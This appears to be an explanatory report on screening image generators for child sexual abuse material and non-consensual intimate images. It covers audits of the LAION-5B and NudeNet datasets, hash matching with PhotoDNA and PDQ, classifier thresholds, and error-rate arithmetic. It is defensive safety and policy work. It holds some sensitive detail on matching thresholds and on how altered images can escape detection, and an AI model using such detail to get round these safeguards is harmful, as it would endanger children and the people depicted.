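# How well dataset audits, hash matching and output classifiers stop image generators from making sexual images of minors and real people

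## How image generators are screened, and how screening errors are counted

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many generators also edit photographs that users upload. People have used them to make sexual images of children, and of real adults without their consent. Developers try to prevent this by searching their training data for abuse material and comparing images with lists of material that child protection bodies have verified. They also run classifiers, which are models that score an image for a property such as nudity or apparent age. All of these checks make mistakes. How much protection they give depends on how often they fail, whether they miss prohibited images or flag acceptable ones, and at what stage of the generator's development or use the errors occur.

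### How a generator learns, and what it can combine

Image generators are trained on captioned images, often billions of them. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion 1.x, a widely used family of generators that anyone can download. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers. An autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers and can expand such an array back into an image. A denoising network does most of the learning. During training, the developer's software adds random noise to the compressed image, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy version and the caption. The software then slightly adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, to reduce the error. To make a new image, the generator starts with pure noise and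 removes it in steps, guided by the prompt at each step. Newer commercial generators can differ in design, but they also learn from images paired with text.

The network mostly learns associations between words and visual features, and it can apply several at once. For example, it can often draw a giraffe in a raincoat even if its training data showed giraffes and raincoats only separately. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, and they do not fully understand when it works.

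Creţu and colleagues point out that the US legal definition of child sexual abuse material combines two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned about children from family photographs and about sex from adult pornography may put the two together, so deleting every abuse image from its training data may not stop it from generating such material.

The child safety nonprofit Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human took this into account in their guidelines, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). They ask developers to find and remove abuse material, and ask those who train open-source models to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. Nobody yet has a reliable way to keep both subjects in the training data and block only their combination. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list this as one of 15 open research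 problems in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*.

Removing abuse images from the training data is still worth doing, because they show real children and a generator can reproduce what it was trained on, sometimes even a specific picture.

### Where a developer can screen

Developers can first screen for abuse material when they collect training data. They can avoid websites known to have hosted it, and check the images they do collect against lists of verified abuse images. The checking tool reduces each image to a short fingerprint, or hash, and looks for that hash on the list. A classifier can then look for abuse images that aren't on any list.

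Before and during training, the developer can filter again by subject, for example by removing explicit images of adults or ordinary images of children, even though both are lawful to hold. OpenAI said in a letter on non-consensual intimate imagery, posted on US senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, that it removes sexually explicit material during model training. Thorn also wants developers to test the model repeatedly at this stage, within the law, and to feed the results back into training.

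Once the generator is in use, screening moves to the individual request. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, the company describes a sequence of checks:

- A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules, before the image generator receives anything.
- A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and any uploaded image that reach the generator, and can stop the job there.
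- The same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The second check examines the upload and the instruction together, which is essential for edited photographs. An ordinary picture of a clothed person would rightly pass any image classifier, and only the accompanying instruction shows an attempt to sexualise that person. The check on the finished picture applies to what the generator actually drew, so it can catch sexual content even when the request was worded innocently.

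Other developers screen at similar points. Runway, which makes video and image generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it compares everything users provide with databases of known abuse material and runs a classifier meant to detect material that no database lists.

Screening continues after release. Developers look for patterns of misuse across an account, close accounts, and send reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. OpenAI says its human experts review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, so they don't see what the classifier misses unless it reaches them another way.

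All of this applies only when the developer runs the service. A closed-weight model stays on the developer's computers, so every request has to pass through the checks. People can download an open-weight model, alter it, and run it without any check on requests or outputs. Kale and colleagues describe content moderation in that setting as not feasible. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of the protective work before release, in the data and the training, where the model's ability to combine subjects undermines that work most.

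### What counts as prohibited

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexually explicit images of anyone under 18, though Thorn notes that the legal age of a minor varies between jurisdictions. Thorn's definition covers lewd images and images that focus on a child's genitals, even if the child is doing nothing sexual. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, whether or not it shows a real child. It ranges from wholly synthetic images to real photographs with generated parts. Creţu and colleagues report that the legal status of drawings and cartoons differs around the world, and that lawyers still debate the status of some AI-generated images.

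Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual images of a real person, including synthetic ones, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. An explicit fake of a real 15-year-old fits this definition, but it is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM) regardless of consent.

To identify an image as CSAM, a detector must establish that it is sexual and that the person in it is under 18. Whether an image is sexual is partly a matter of judgement, and the person's age is often a guess, because 17-year-olds and young adults often look alike. A person invented by an image generator has only an apparent age.

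Material is called known if a child protection body has verified and listed it, and novel if not. Matching against a list is useful for known images, but François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) write in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that novel ones are the most likely to show a child in ongoing danger. List matching is a sensible check on training data and uploads, but a very weak one on a generator's output, because a newly generated image is novel by definition. To screen output, the developer has to rely on classifiers.

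Sexual images of adults are harder to screen in one respect, because whether they are abusive depends on who they show and what that person agreed to, and consent can't be determined from the image. A sexual image of a minor is prohibited regardless of permission, so at least in principle the image alone is enough to identify it. A nudity classifier may give identical scores to an explicit photograph that a model posed for and a fake of somebody's colleague. To separate them, a developer would have to know whether the face belongs to a real person, who that person is, and whether they consented.

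A developer can avoid those questions by blocking all sexual output, or all sexual edits of photographs of people. This causes overrefusal, the blocking of requests and images that the rules would otherwise allow.

### How to count the errors

Suppose a filter looks at a batch of images and flags some of them. Five measures describe how well it did.

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of prohibited images that the filter flags. The false negative rate is the share of prohibited images that it misses, so the two rates add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of *permitted* images that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are prohibited. The base rate is the share of all screened images that are prohibited, and it doesn't depend on the filter.

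People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. They have different denominators, and when prohibited images are rare the gap between them is enormous. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all images that are prohibited and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all images that are permitted but flagged.

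An invented example illustrates the formula. Of 1,000,000 images, 100 are prohibited, a base rate of 0.01%. The filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. Precision is this low even though the filter is working as expected, because there are 9,999 permitted images for every prohibited one, and wrongly flagging 1% of the permitted images produces far more false alarms than correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one permitted image in roughly 11,000.

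If one image in ten is prohibited, as might happen in a batch of pictures that users have already reported, the same filter's precision rises to about 91%. On a test set that is half prohibited and half permitted, it reaches 99%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and a high figure from a balanced laboratory test can be almost useless for predicting precision on live traffic. In the model card for its CSAM image classifier, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works, OpenAI (2026) separates offline from online evaluations and explains in a separate section what precision means in the online one.

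*Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If nearly all of them are permitted, a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 40 million images a week, more than any plausible team of reviewers could look at. Even a rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about 400,000. These rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI's real ones may be much lower.

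### Moving the threshold

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold, the score at which the filter flags an image. Raising it makes the filter more cautious about flagging. Here is the same invented batch at three settings, again with made-up rates:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False negative rate | False positive rate | Prohibited images flagged | Permitted images flagged | Precision |
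|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 3% | 5% | 97 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 30% | 0.1% | 70 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |

At the high setting, the filter flags about 9,000 fewer permitted images than at the middle setting but misses 20 more prohibited ones. The base rate stays at 0.01% because the filter's setting doesn't change what people upload or generate. Hash matching involves a similar choice when the fingerprints allow for near copies. The threshold is then the maximum distance at which two fingerprints still count as a match, and a larger distance catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images.

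The best threshold for a classifier depends on what happens when it flags an image. If the image is only removed from a training set of billions, a false alarm does almost no harm, so a low threshold makes sense. Wrongly blocking an output annoys a user, while a wrong report to the authorities can seriously harm an innocent person. A developer may reasonably run the same classifier at different thresholds at different points of screening.

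Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would nearly double the precision.

Combining two filters can also help. Suppose two filters each have the middle setting's rates and their mistakes are unrelated. If a flag from either one is enough, the pair catches 99% of prohibited images, but the false positive rate almost doubles, to 1.99%. If both must flag an image, precision rises to about 45% and detection falls to 81%. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same images, such as blurred ones and those of people of uncertain age, so the gains are smaller in practice.

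### Who can measure these rates

Reviewers can check precision fairly easily by looking at the images the filter flagged. The detection rate is much harder to check because it also depends on the prohibited images the filter missed. In the invented example, the 989,911 unflagged images contain 10 prohibited ones, so a reviewer sampling at random would look at about 99,000 images for each one found. The practical alternative is a test set whose prohibited images are already labelled, but the law restricts such sets.

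Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues note in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that possessing CSAM is a crime in most places. Kale and colleagues add that generating it on purpose is also illegal, even to test a model. Few organisations can lawfully build a detector from real examples, and outsiders can seldom check one. François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for novel CSAM in April 2026, and wrote that the makers published little standardised information about where these classifiers fail. They argue that engineers without this information set thresholds wrongly, misdirect human reviewers, and sometimes give up on the tools.

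## Auditing a training dataset for abuse images

A dataset audit checks an existing training dataset for prohibited content. Its builders can carry one out, and so can outsiders if the dataset is public. Nobody can look through billions of images one at a time, and every quicker method misses some abuse images. An audit can therefore confirm that a dataset contains abuse images and count the ones it finds, but finding none is very little evidence that the dataset is free of them.

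LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to images that developers have used to train several well-known generators. In 2023 an outsider warned the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that researched harm from online technology, that some entries looked like abuse material. The group's chief technologist, David Thiel, told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that the first sample he checked matched no known abuse images. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, wrote that people had put a lot of time into searching for such images "and none has been found", as quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). After further searching, Thiel reported more than a thousand confirmed abuse images in December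 2023.

### Who may look at the images

An auditor usually can't open a suspected abuse image to check it. 404 Media reports that most institutions in the United States, including Stanford, may not view CSAM even to verify a match. Canadian law makes some exceptions for research. In the UK, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down, has an agreement with the public prosecutor that lets its staff download, view and keep the images. Two forensic researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have law enforcement status that lets them view such images, but only in a secured police facility under surveillance cameras.

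Thiel's group therefore did not view the images. An outside service fetched each one, checked it against lists of known abuse material, and sent the group only the result. The group then passed the links to the matched images to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's tip line for online child abuse and whose analysts may legally view such material.

Having such a body confirm matches also makes the count more accurate. Thiel told Hendrix that false matches are unlikely but do occur, and that C3P's analysts could discard them. The analysts also set aside images in which they couldn't judge the person's age, which can't be done by matching fingerprints. They can also act on what they see. Protect Children, a Finnish organisation whose analysts work within C3P's image-detection project, says they review every image both to verify it and to trigger a removal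 request. C3P and its partners have sent more than 2.25 million such requests to online services.

The same laws probably delayed the discovery. According to Thiel, people who worked with LAION's data had shared rumours of abuse images for some time, but nobody had counted the images. Anyone who searched for them risked breaking the law, and anyone who came across one by accident had to report it.

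### Pornography in the earlier LAION data

Outsiders had already shown that LAION's data contained a lot of pornography. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German nonprofit, released a smaller dataset called LAION-400M in 2021. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched its 414 million entries using non-sexual words and found pornography, including images of rape and photoshopped pictures of female celebrities. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the content was explicit.

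LAION had automatically labelled each entry with an estimate of whether its image was explicit. Birhane and colleagues tested these labels on groups of entries, one of which contained 11,782 entries with sexual words in the caption or web address. LAION had labelled 9,327 of these as unlikely to be explicit and only 164 as explicit. Some of those labels were presumably right, since the researchers also found harmless pictures with obscene captions. They still judged the labels unreliable as a filter, and argued that developers need to check each image and its text together.

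Google also audited LAION-400M. It had trained its Imagen generator partly on that dataset, and in 2022 it decided not to release the model after the audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, Fortune (2023) reports. Neither audit gave a count of abuse images of children.

### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B followed in 2022. LAION built it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. Each entry contains a link to an image, its caption, its dimensions and a few automatic estimates, such as how likely the image is to be explicit. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, as LAION stressed in a December 2023 statement. To train a generator, a developer runs a program that downloads them from the links.

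It's unclear how the law treats a list of links to abuse images, but someone who has downloaded the images is in a much worse legal position. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set had CSAM on their computers, unless they had gone to extraordinary lengths to prevent it.

LAION tried to filter out illegal content before release, but knew that some might remain. One of its engineers wrote in 2021 that "there's no guarantee all of them are out." Thiel criticises LAION for filtering without consulting a child protection organisation, which could have supplied fingerprints of known abuse images. He thinks LAION could then have removed every known image while assembling the dataset.

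Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known abuse images and many new candidates that outside bodies then verified. Of the 3,226 suspected items he found, the outside bodies validated 1,008. The other 2,218 are not all false alarms. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches "where possible", and an item could remain unconfirmed because the person's age was unclear.

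LAION later described the 1,008 links as 0.000017% of the dataset, but that figure counts every entry Thiel didn't examine as clean. He had examined about 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), or roughly half a percent of the whole. About 1 in 32,000 of those was a confirmed abuse image. Applying that rate to all 5.85 billion entries would give about 184,000 images, but this estimate is no better, because Thiel had deliberately picked entries that were more likely than average to be abusive. The audit supports a minimum of about a thousand images but can't establish a precise maximum.

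### Why the real number is higher

In a passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel calls the count "inherently a significant undercount." The half-percent sample is one reason.

Dead links also cause audits to undercount abuse images. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked no longer led to an image. If the missing images were abusive as often as the surviving ones, the true number for the checked entries would be about 43% higher than the number found. Thiel gave a range of 30 to 50%, and he expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other images. An image that had vanished by late 2023 could still have been online when a developer downloaded the dataset a year earlier, so a generator may have been trained on images that auditors can no longer check.

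The lists of known material are also incomplete. Thiel used a classifier from Thorn to look for unlisted images, but he says the limited accuracy of classifiers is another reason for undercounting.

Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the problem was two to five times the size of what he had found. For the confirmed images, that would mean a total of roughly 2,000 to 5,000. This is a guess, though an informed one, since Thiel knew the data best.

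None of these figures includes non-consensual images of adults. Thiel said the dataset contained many of them, such as nude selfies that their subjects probably never wanted distributed, but he gave no number. He probably couldn't have counted them, since a picture doesn't show whether the person consented and often leaves their age unclear.

### What LAION removed

LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M as soon as the findings came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. It said it could have acted sooner with an earlier warning. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers normally tell the affected organisation first.

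In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. The IWF, C3P and Thiel had supplied fingerprints of known or suspected abuse images. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had computed for its own entries in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a link.

| Source of the list | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
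| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but the lists overlap, so LAION removed 2,236 distinct links. These include the 1,008 that outside bodies had validated for Thiel. A developer who had used only the IWF's list would have found less than 1% of the links that LAION removed, even though that list has more than two million fingerprints.

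LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links leading to abuse images known to its partners, while Thiel calls his own, smaller number an undercount. They were counting different things, as LAION was estimating how many links to listed images still worked in 2024. It reasoned that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were probably dead, because Thiel had found only 1,008 live ones. The 2,236 figure is a sensible ceiling on working links, at least for exact copies of listed files, which were all that these fingerprints could match.

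Dead links and abuse images that nobody had listed also count toward what developers trained on. LAION goes too far in saying that its figure "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of links, because the comparison could only detect known material, using 16 million fingerprints. LAION also never looked at the images, so a few of the 2,236 matches may be wrong, but the number is still closer to a minimum than a maximum for what the dataset once contained.

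Besides removing the links on the lists, LAION used automatic filters to remove about 65 million entries from one version of the new dataset and 176 million from a stricter one. Most of this material was only suspicious or explicit. The filters probably removed some unlisted abuse images too, but nobody knows how many. They also solved a problem Thiel had worried about, that people could use a corrected dataset to find the links it left out. In Re-LAION-5B, those few thousand links are hidden among tens of millions of harmless links that were also removed.

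Human Rights Watch had separately reported 399 links to pictures that were not abusive but might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm such information in only some of the pictures but removed all the matching links.

LAION concluded that current filters aren't reliable enough to keep abuse images out of a web-scale dataset, and that developers should get fingerprint lists from child protection organisations. Thiel had said LAION should have done much the same from the start.

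### Copies and models already in circulation

Re-LAION-5B replaced LAION's own list but didn't change the copies on other people's computers. The Stanford Internet Observatory had urged everyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or get help cleaning it, and LAION asked users of the old version to switch to the new one or remove the same entries from their copies. Compliance was voluntary, and neither organisation could check who complied.

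Many people had copies of LAION-5B. Knowing Machines, a project that studies training data, counted 1,331 citations of the paper that introduced the dataset, and thought that many commercial models, perhaps hundreds, had probably used it. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it. Stability AI, which funded the development of Stable Diffusion, said that its own models had used a filtered subset, but didn't say whether that subset had contained abuse images.

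DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions, also comes from Common Crawl, and its makers say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times when Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool for personal information in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They weren't looking for CSAM, so their audit can't settle whether CommonPool contains the same abuse links. They estimate that the program CommonPool's makers used to blur people's faces missed at least 100 million of them, which is a reason to doubt automatic cleaning at this scale.

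Trained models are even harder to clean up than datasets, because they don't store their training images as files that can be deleted, and removing a link from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on the image. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that when the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out, Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to download for more than eight months after the audit. Runway removed it from a public repository the day before Re-LAION-5B came out, and described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models.

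That withdrawal makes the model harder for new users to find, but everyone who had already downloaded it still has it. In 2023, Thiel estimated that probably thousands of other models were based on that version.

### Contaminated data and what a model can do

Thiel wrote that the presence of abuse images in LAION-5B doesn't necessarily have a drastic effect beyond a model's existing ability to combine sex and children, though it "likely does still exert influence." In the interview, he attributed the generators' ability to make abuse images to a combination of factors. Stable Diffusion's developers trained early versions on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including entries that LAION's own label rated as explicit. This training data included most of the abuse images he found, along with explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children.

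An audit of the data can't separate these causes. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the abuse images and compare what they produce, which would be illegal almost everywhere. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a lawful experiment of this kind with images of violence, nudity, weapons and other unsafe subjects. When given prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, models trained on more of them produced more, but a model trained on none still produced some. Unsafe images made up 1.2% of the original dataset in that experiment, while the share of known abuse images in LAION-5B was tens of thousands of times smaller, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to abuse images.

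Thiel noted that some abuse images appeared in LAION-5B repeatedly, which could strengthen a model's memory of particular victims. Duplication was common in LAION's data generally. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites an earlier finding that nearly 30% of the entries in LAION-2B-en, the English-language part of LAION-5B, were duplicates. A few hundred pictures of one child might therefore considerably affect a model's ability to produce images resembling that child, even if they hardly affect what it can do in general, but the published audits don't test this.

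So an audit doesn't prove that a model's abilities come from abuse images, or that the model is safe. The images should be removed even without such proof, because every developer who downloads them copies a record of a real child's abuse.

### Datasets that outsiders can't check

Outsiders could audit LAION-5B because LAION published it. Thiel thought it would be a mistake to treat his findings as an argument against open datasets, though he expected some people to do so. He suspected that closed datasets had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted their owners to open them to audits.

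Since then, information about closed datasets has come from companies' own statements or from lawsuits. Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse items that it had found in its AI training data during 2025 and removed before training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), though the company says many were false positives. In August 2026 an abuse survivor sued xAI, alleging that it had trained its Grok system on images of her abuse, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). The allegation does not come from an audit of xAI's data.

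LAION published its dataset, which led to a public audit, damaging headlines and eventually a cleaner dataset. This creates a slightly perverse incentive for companies to publish nothing, because they then avoid the audit and the headlines, even though they also miss the cleanup that followed.

### A dataset for building safeguards

In October 2025 C3P found abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography websites. Researchers used the dataset to train a nudity classifier, the kind of tool that developers use to screen training data and output.

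Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) combined fingerprint matching with manual review, which was possible because they may lawfully view the images. They found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors, according to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. Some showed sexual acts involving children, and more than 120 showed victims whom C3P knew of or the authorities had identified. In the National Post, Taylor (2025), *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images*, reported this as more than 120 victims, but one victim can appear in many images, and C3P didn't say how many people the images showed.

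The 680 images are about one in a thousand of those in NudeNet, compared with about one in ten thousand suspected items in the part of LAION-5B that Thiel examined. The auditors' methods may explain some of the difference, but NudeNet's makers also set out to collect nudity, and anyone who gathers explicit images from the web without checking ages should expect to pick up some of minors. This count is also a minimum, because C3P looked only for material it already knew about.

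NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. C3P reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Teams that worked with the images may have unknowingly had CSAM on their computers for years. Running only the classifier did not put CSAM on a team's computers, but the classifier had been trained partly on it.

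The contamination probably had little effect on the classifier's accuracy, because it affected only one image in a thousand, and C3P doesn't suggest otherwise. C3P objects that researchers trying to build a safeguard had copied and shared abuse images for six years, and that this was "largely preventable." After C3P sent a removal notice, the images were no longer available from the website that had distributed the dataset, but as with LAION-5B, this didn't remove the copies people already had.

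C3P wants distributors and users of datasets to take steps to make sure the datasets contain no abuse images, if necessary with help from a body that can verify them. It also wants university ethics boards to ask researchers where their images come from. Some researchers already check their images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) studies how to recognise, without producing any images, generators that someone has adapted to make CSAM. The researchers collected adult sexual content from the internet, ran Thorn's detection software over it before training, and removed everything the software flagged. They acknowledge that the remaining images may include some of adults who never consented, and that using those images could hurt the people in them again.

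## Matching images against lists of known abuse material

Hash matching compares image fingerprints, called hashes, so a developer can look for known abuse images without possessing any of them. The type of hash and the similarity required for a match affect how many copies it finds and how many innocent pictures it flags.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, identifies one particular file. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash. If two exact hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical, so false alarms are negligible. But websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, and an exact hash no longer matches after either change. LAION used exact hashes to clean LAION-5B.

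A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, explains a simple version. The software converts a photograph to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. Each square gets a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average square. The digits, read row by row, form a 25-digit hash. Mild compression hardly affects which squares are bright, so a compressed copy gets the same hash or a very similar one.

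The match distance measures how much two hashes differ. For hashes made of ones and zeros, it is usually the number of positions at which they differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, 01000 and 01010 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. The developer sets a threshold, which is the largest distance that still counts as a match.

PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2019 for anyone to use, works the same way but describes each picture in more detail. It breaks the shrunken picture into wave-like patterns of light and dark, and uses 256 digits to record which patterns are stronger than the median. Two unrelated pictures should differ on about half of the digits by chance, a distance of about 128. PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal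 Police and Monash University.

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and it has become the standard tool for finding known CSAM. Microsoft licenses it to approved organisations and has never published the full method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together a likely account from what is public. PhotoDNA shrinks the picture, divides it into 36 overlapping squares, and measures the edges in each square in four directions. This gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual distance between two such hashes, *x* and *y*, is

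*d*(*x*, *y*) = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₁₄₄ − *y*₁₄₄)²)

The distance between two PhotoDNA hashes ranges from 0, for identical hashes, to 3,060. PDQ uses a different scale, so a PhotoDNA threshold of 150 can't be compared directly with a PDQ threshold of 30.

Neither system recognises what a picture shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two similar photographs of different hamburgers may. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports real cases from pHash, the older method on which Meta based PDQ. pHash put unrelated pictures at a distance of only 1 when they had the same simple layout, such as horizontal stripes or a single product on a white background. PDQ also calculates a quality score so users can set aside pictures with too little detail for a reliable hash.

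### Who keeps the lists

A developer needs matching software and a list of hashes, and the two often come from different organisations. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, names the main suppliers. NCMEC offers a list of known CSAM and separate lists of other exploitative content and of AI-generated CSAM. The IWF runs Image Intercept, a matching service for small companies. Thorn sells Safer, a ready-made detection service for known material. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, can pass on PhotoDNA licences to eligible companies. A separate list, StopNCII, covers adults' intimate images.

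These lists overlap, partly because the organizations that maintain them share them. The IWF says in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* that all its PhotoDNA hashes are available through NCMEC's platform, and that IWF staff verified and graded the material behind each one. Companies may also add hashes of material they identified themselves, according to the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection*.

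Outsiders can't easily check such a list, since a hash doesn't show why somebody added it and the original image is illegal to possess. NCMEC therefore hired the content moderation company Concentrix to audit its list (Concentrix, 2024). In late 2023, nine moderators at an NCMEC facility checked all 213,037 images and 325,885 videos, with two independent reviews of each. The moderators disagreed with NCMEC, or couldn't reach a judgement, on 59 of the 538,922 items. Fifty of these did not meet the US legal definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

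The audit of NCMEC's list found about one questionable entry in 9,000. So few wrong entries would cause very few false alarms, so most false alarms would have to come from innocent pictures whose hashes happen to be close to that of a correct entry. The audit didn't cover other organisations' lists, and it couldn't show what was missing from NCMEC's.

Switching to a better hash function is also harder than updating most software. Ofcom notes that nobody knows how to convert a list from one hash function to another. The organization that maintains the list has to compute new hashes from the original images, or rebuild the list from scratch if it hasn't kept them.

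### How the threshold trades misses for false alarms

Steinebach, a researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer SIT, tested PhotoDNA on a deliberately difficult set of 2,000 photographs of a group of cheerleaders in similar poses. He saved a compressed copy of each and measured how many copies matched their originals at different thresholds, and how many photographs matched a different photograph.

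| Largest distance that counts as a match | Compressed copies that matched | Photographs that matched a different one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.6% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.8% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.55% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold from 100 to 175 caught nearly all the copies missed at 100, with no false matches. Raising it further improved detection by less than half a percentage point and produced false matches. Steinebach considers 150 to 175 a good compromise, but warns that a service comparing billions of pictures with a much longer list may need a lower threshold.

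PDQ did about as well with routine changes. Dalins and colleagues ran one of the few published tests on real abuse images, using 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material in ten Australian investigations. They converted each image to a randomly chosen file format. The hashes of 99.96% of the copies were within the recommended distance of 30 from the original's hash, and nearly 95% were identical to it. These tests compared each copy only with its own original, so they give a detection rate but no false positive rate.

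McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, made about 50 million comparisons between unrelated photographs from Flickr. The PDQ hashes of two photographs usually differed in close to half their digits, as they should for unrelated images, so chance matches should be rare. One of the other hash functions they tested did much worse, giving 5,527 photographs the same hash. They left out PhotoDNA because they couldn't readily get access to it.

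Altered images can escape a match. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), which tested a wide range of alterations to product photographs, PDQ correctly identified only about half of the copies at a strict threshold. A looser threshold would not have helped much, because the scores of true matches and unrelated pictures overlapped near the cutoff. The 99% figures therefore apply to copies that have undergone ordinary processing, and are weak evidence about how well matching works on deliberately altered copies.

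### Claimed and measured error rates

The best-known claim about PhotoDNA is that it makes at most one false match in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated it in a 2023 report and said it was "based on testing." *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven, traces the number to a 2019 report by Farid, which doesn't explain where it comes from.

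The same number was already a design target in 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed that any matching technology must wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion and correctly flag at least 99% of abuse images. The interviewer in SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) described these figures to Farid as requirements from that period. No published test since then seems to have measured whether the technology meets them.

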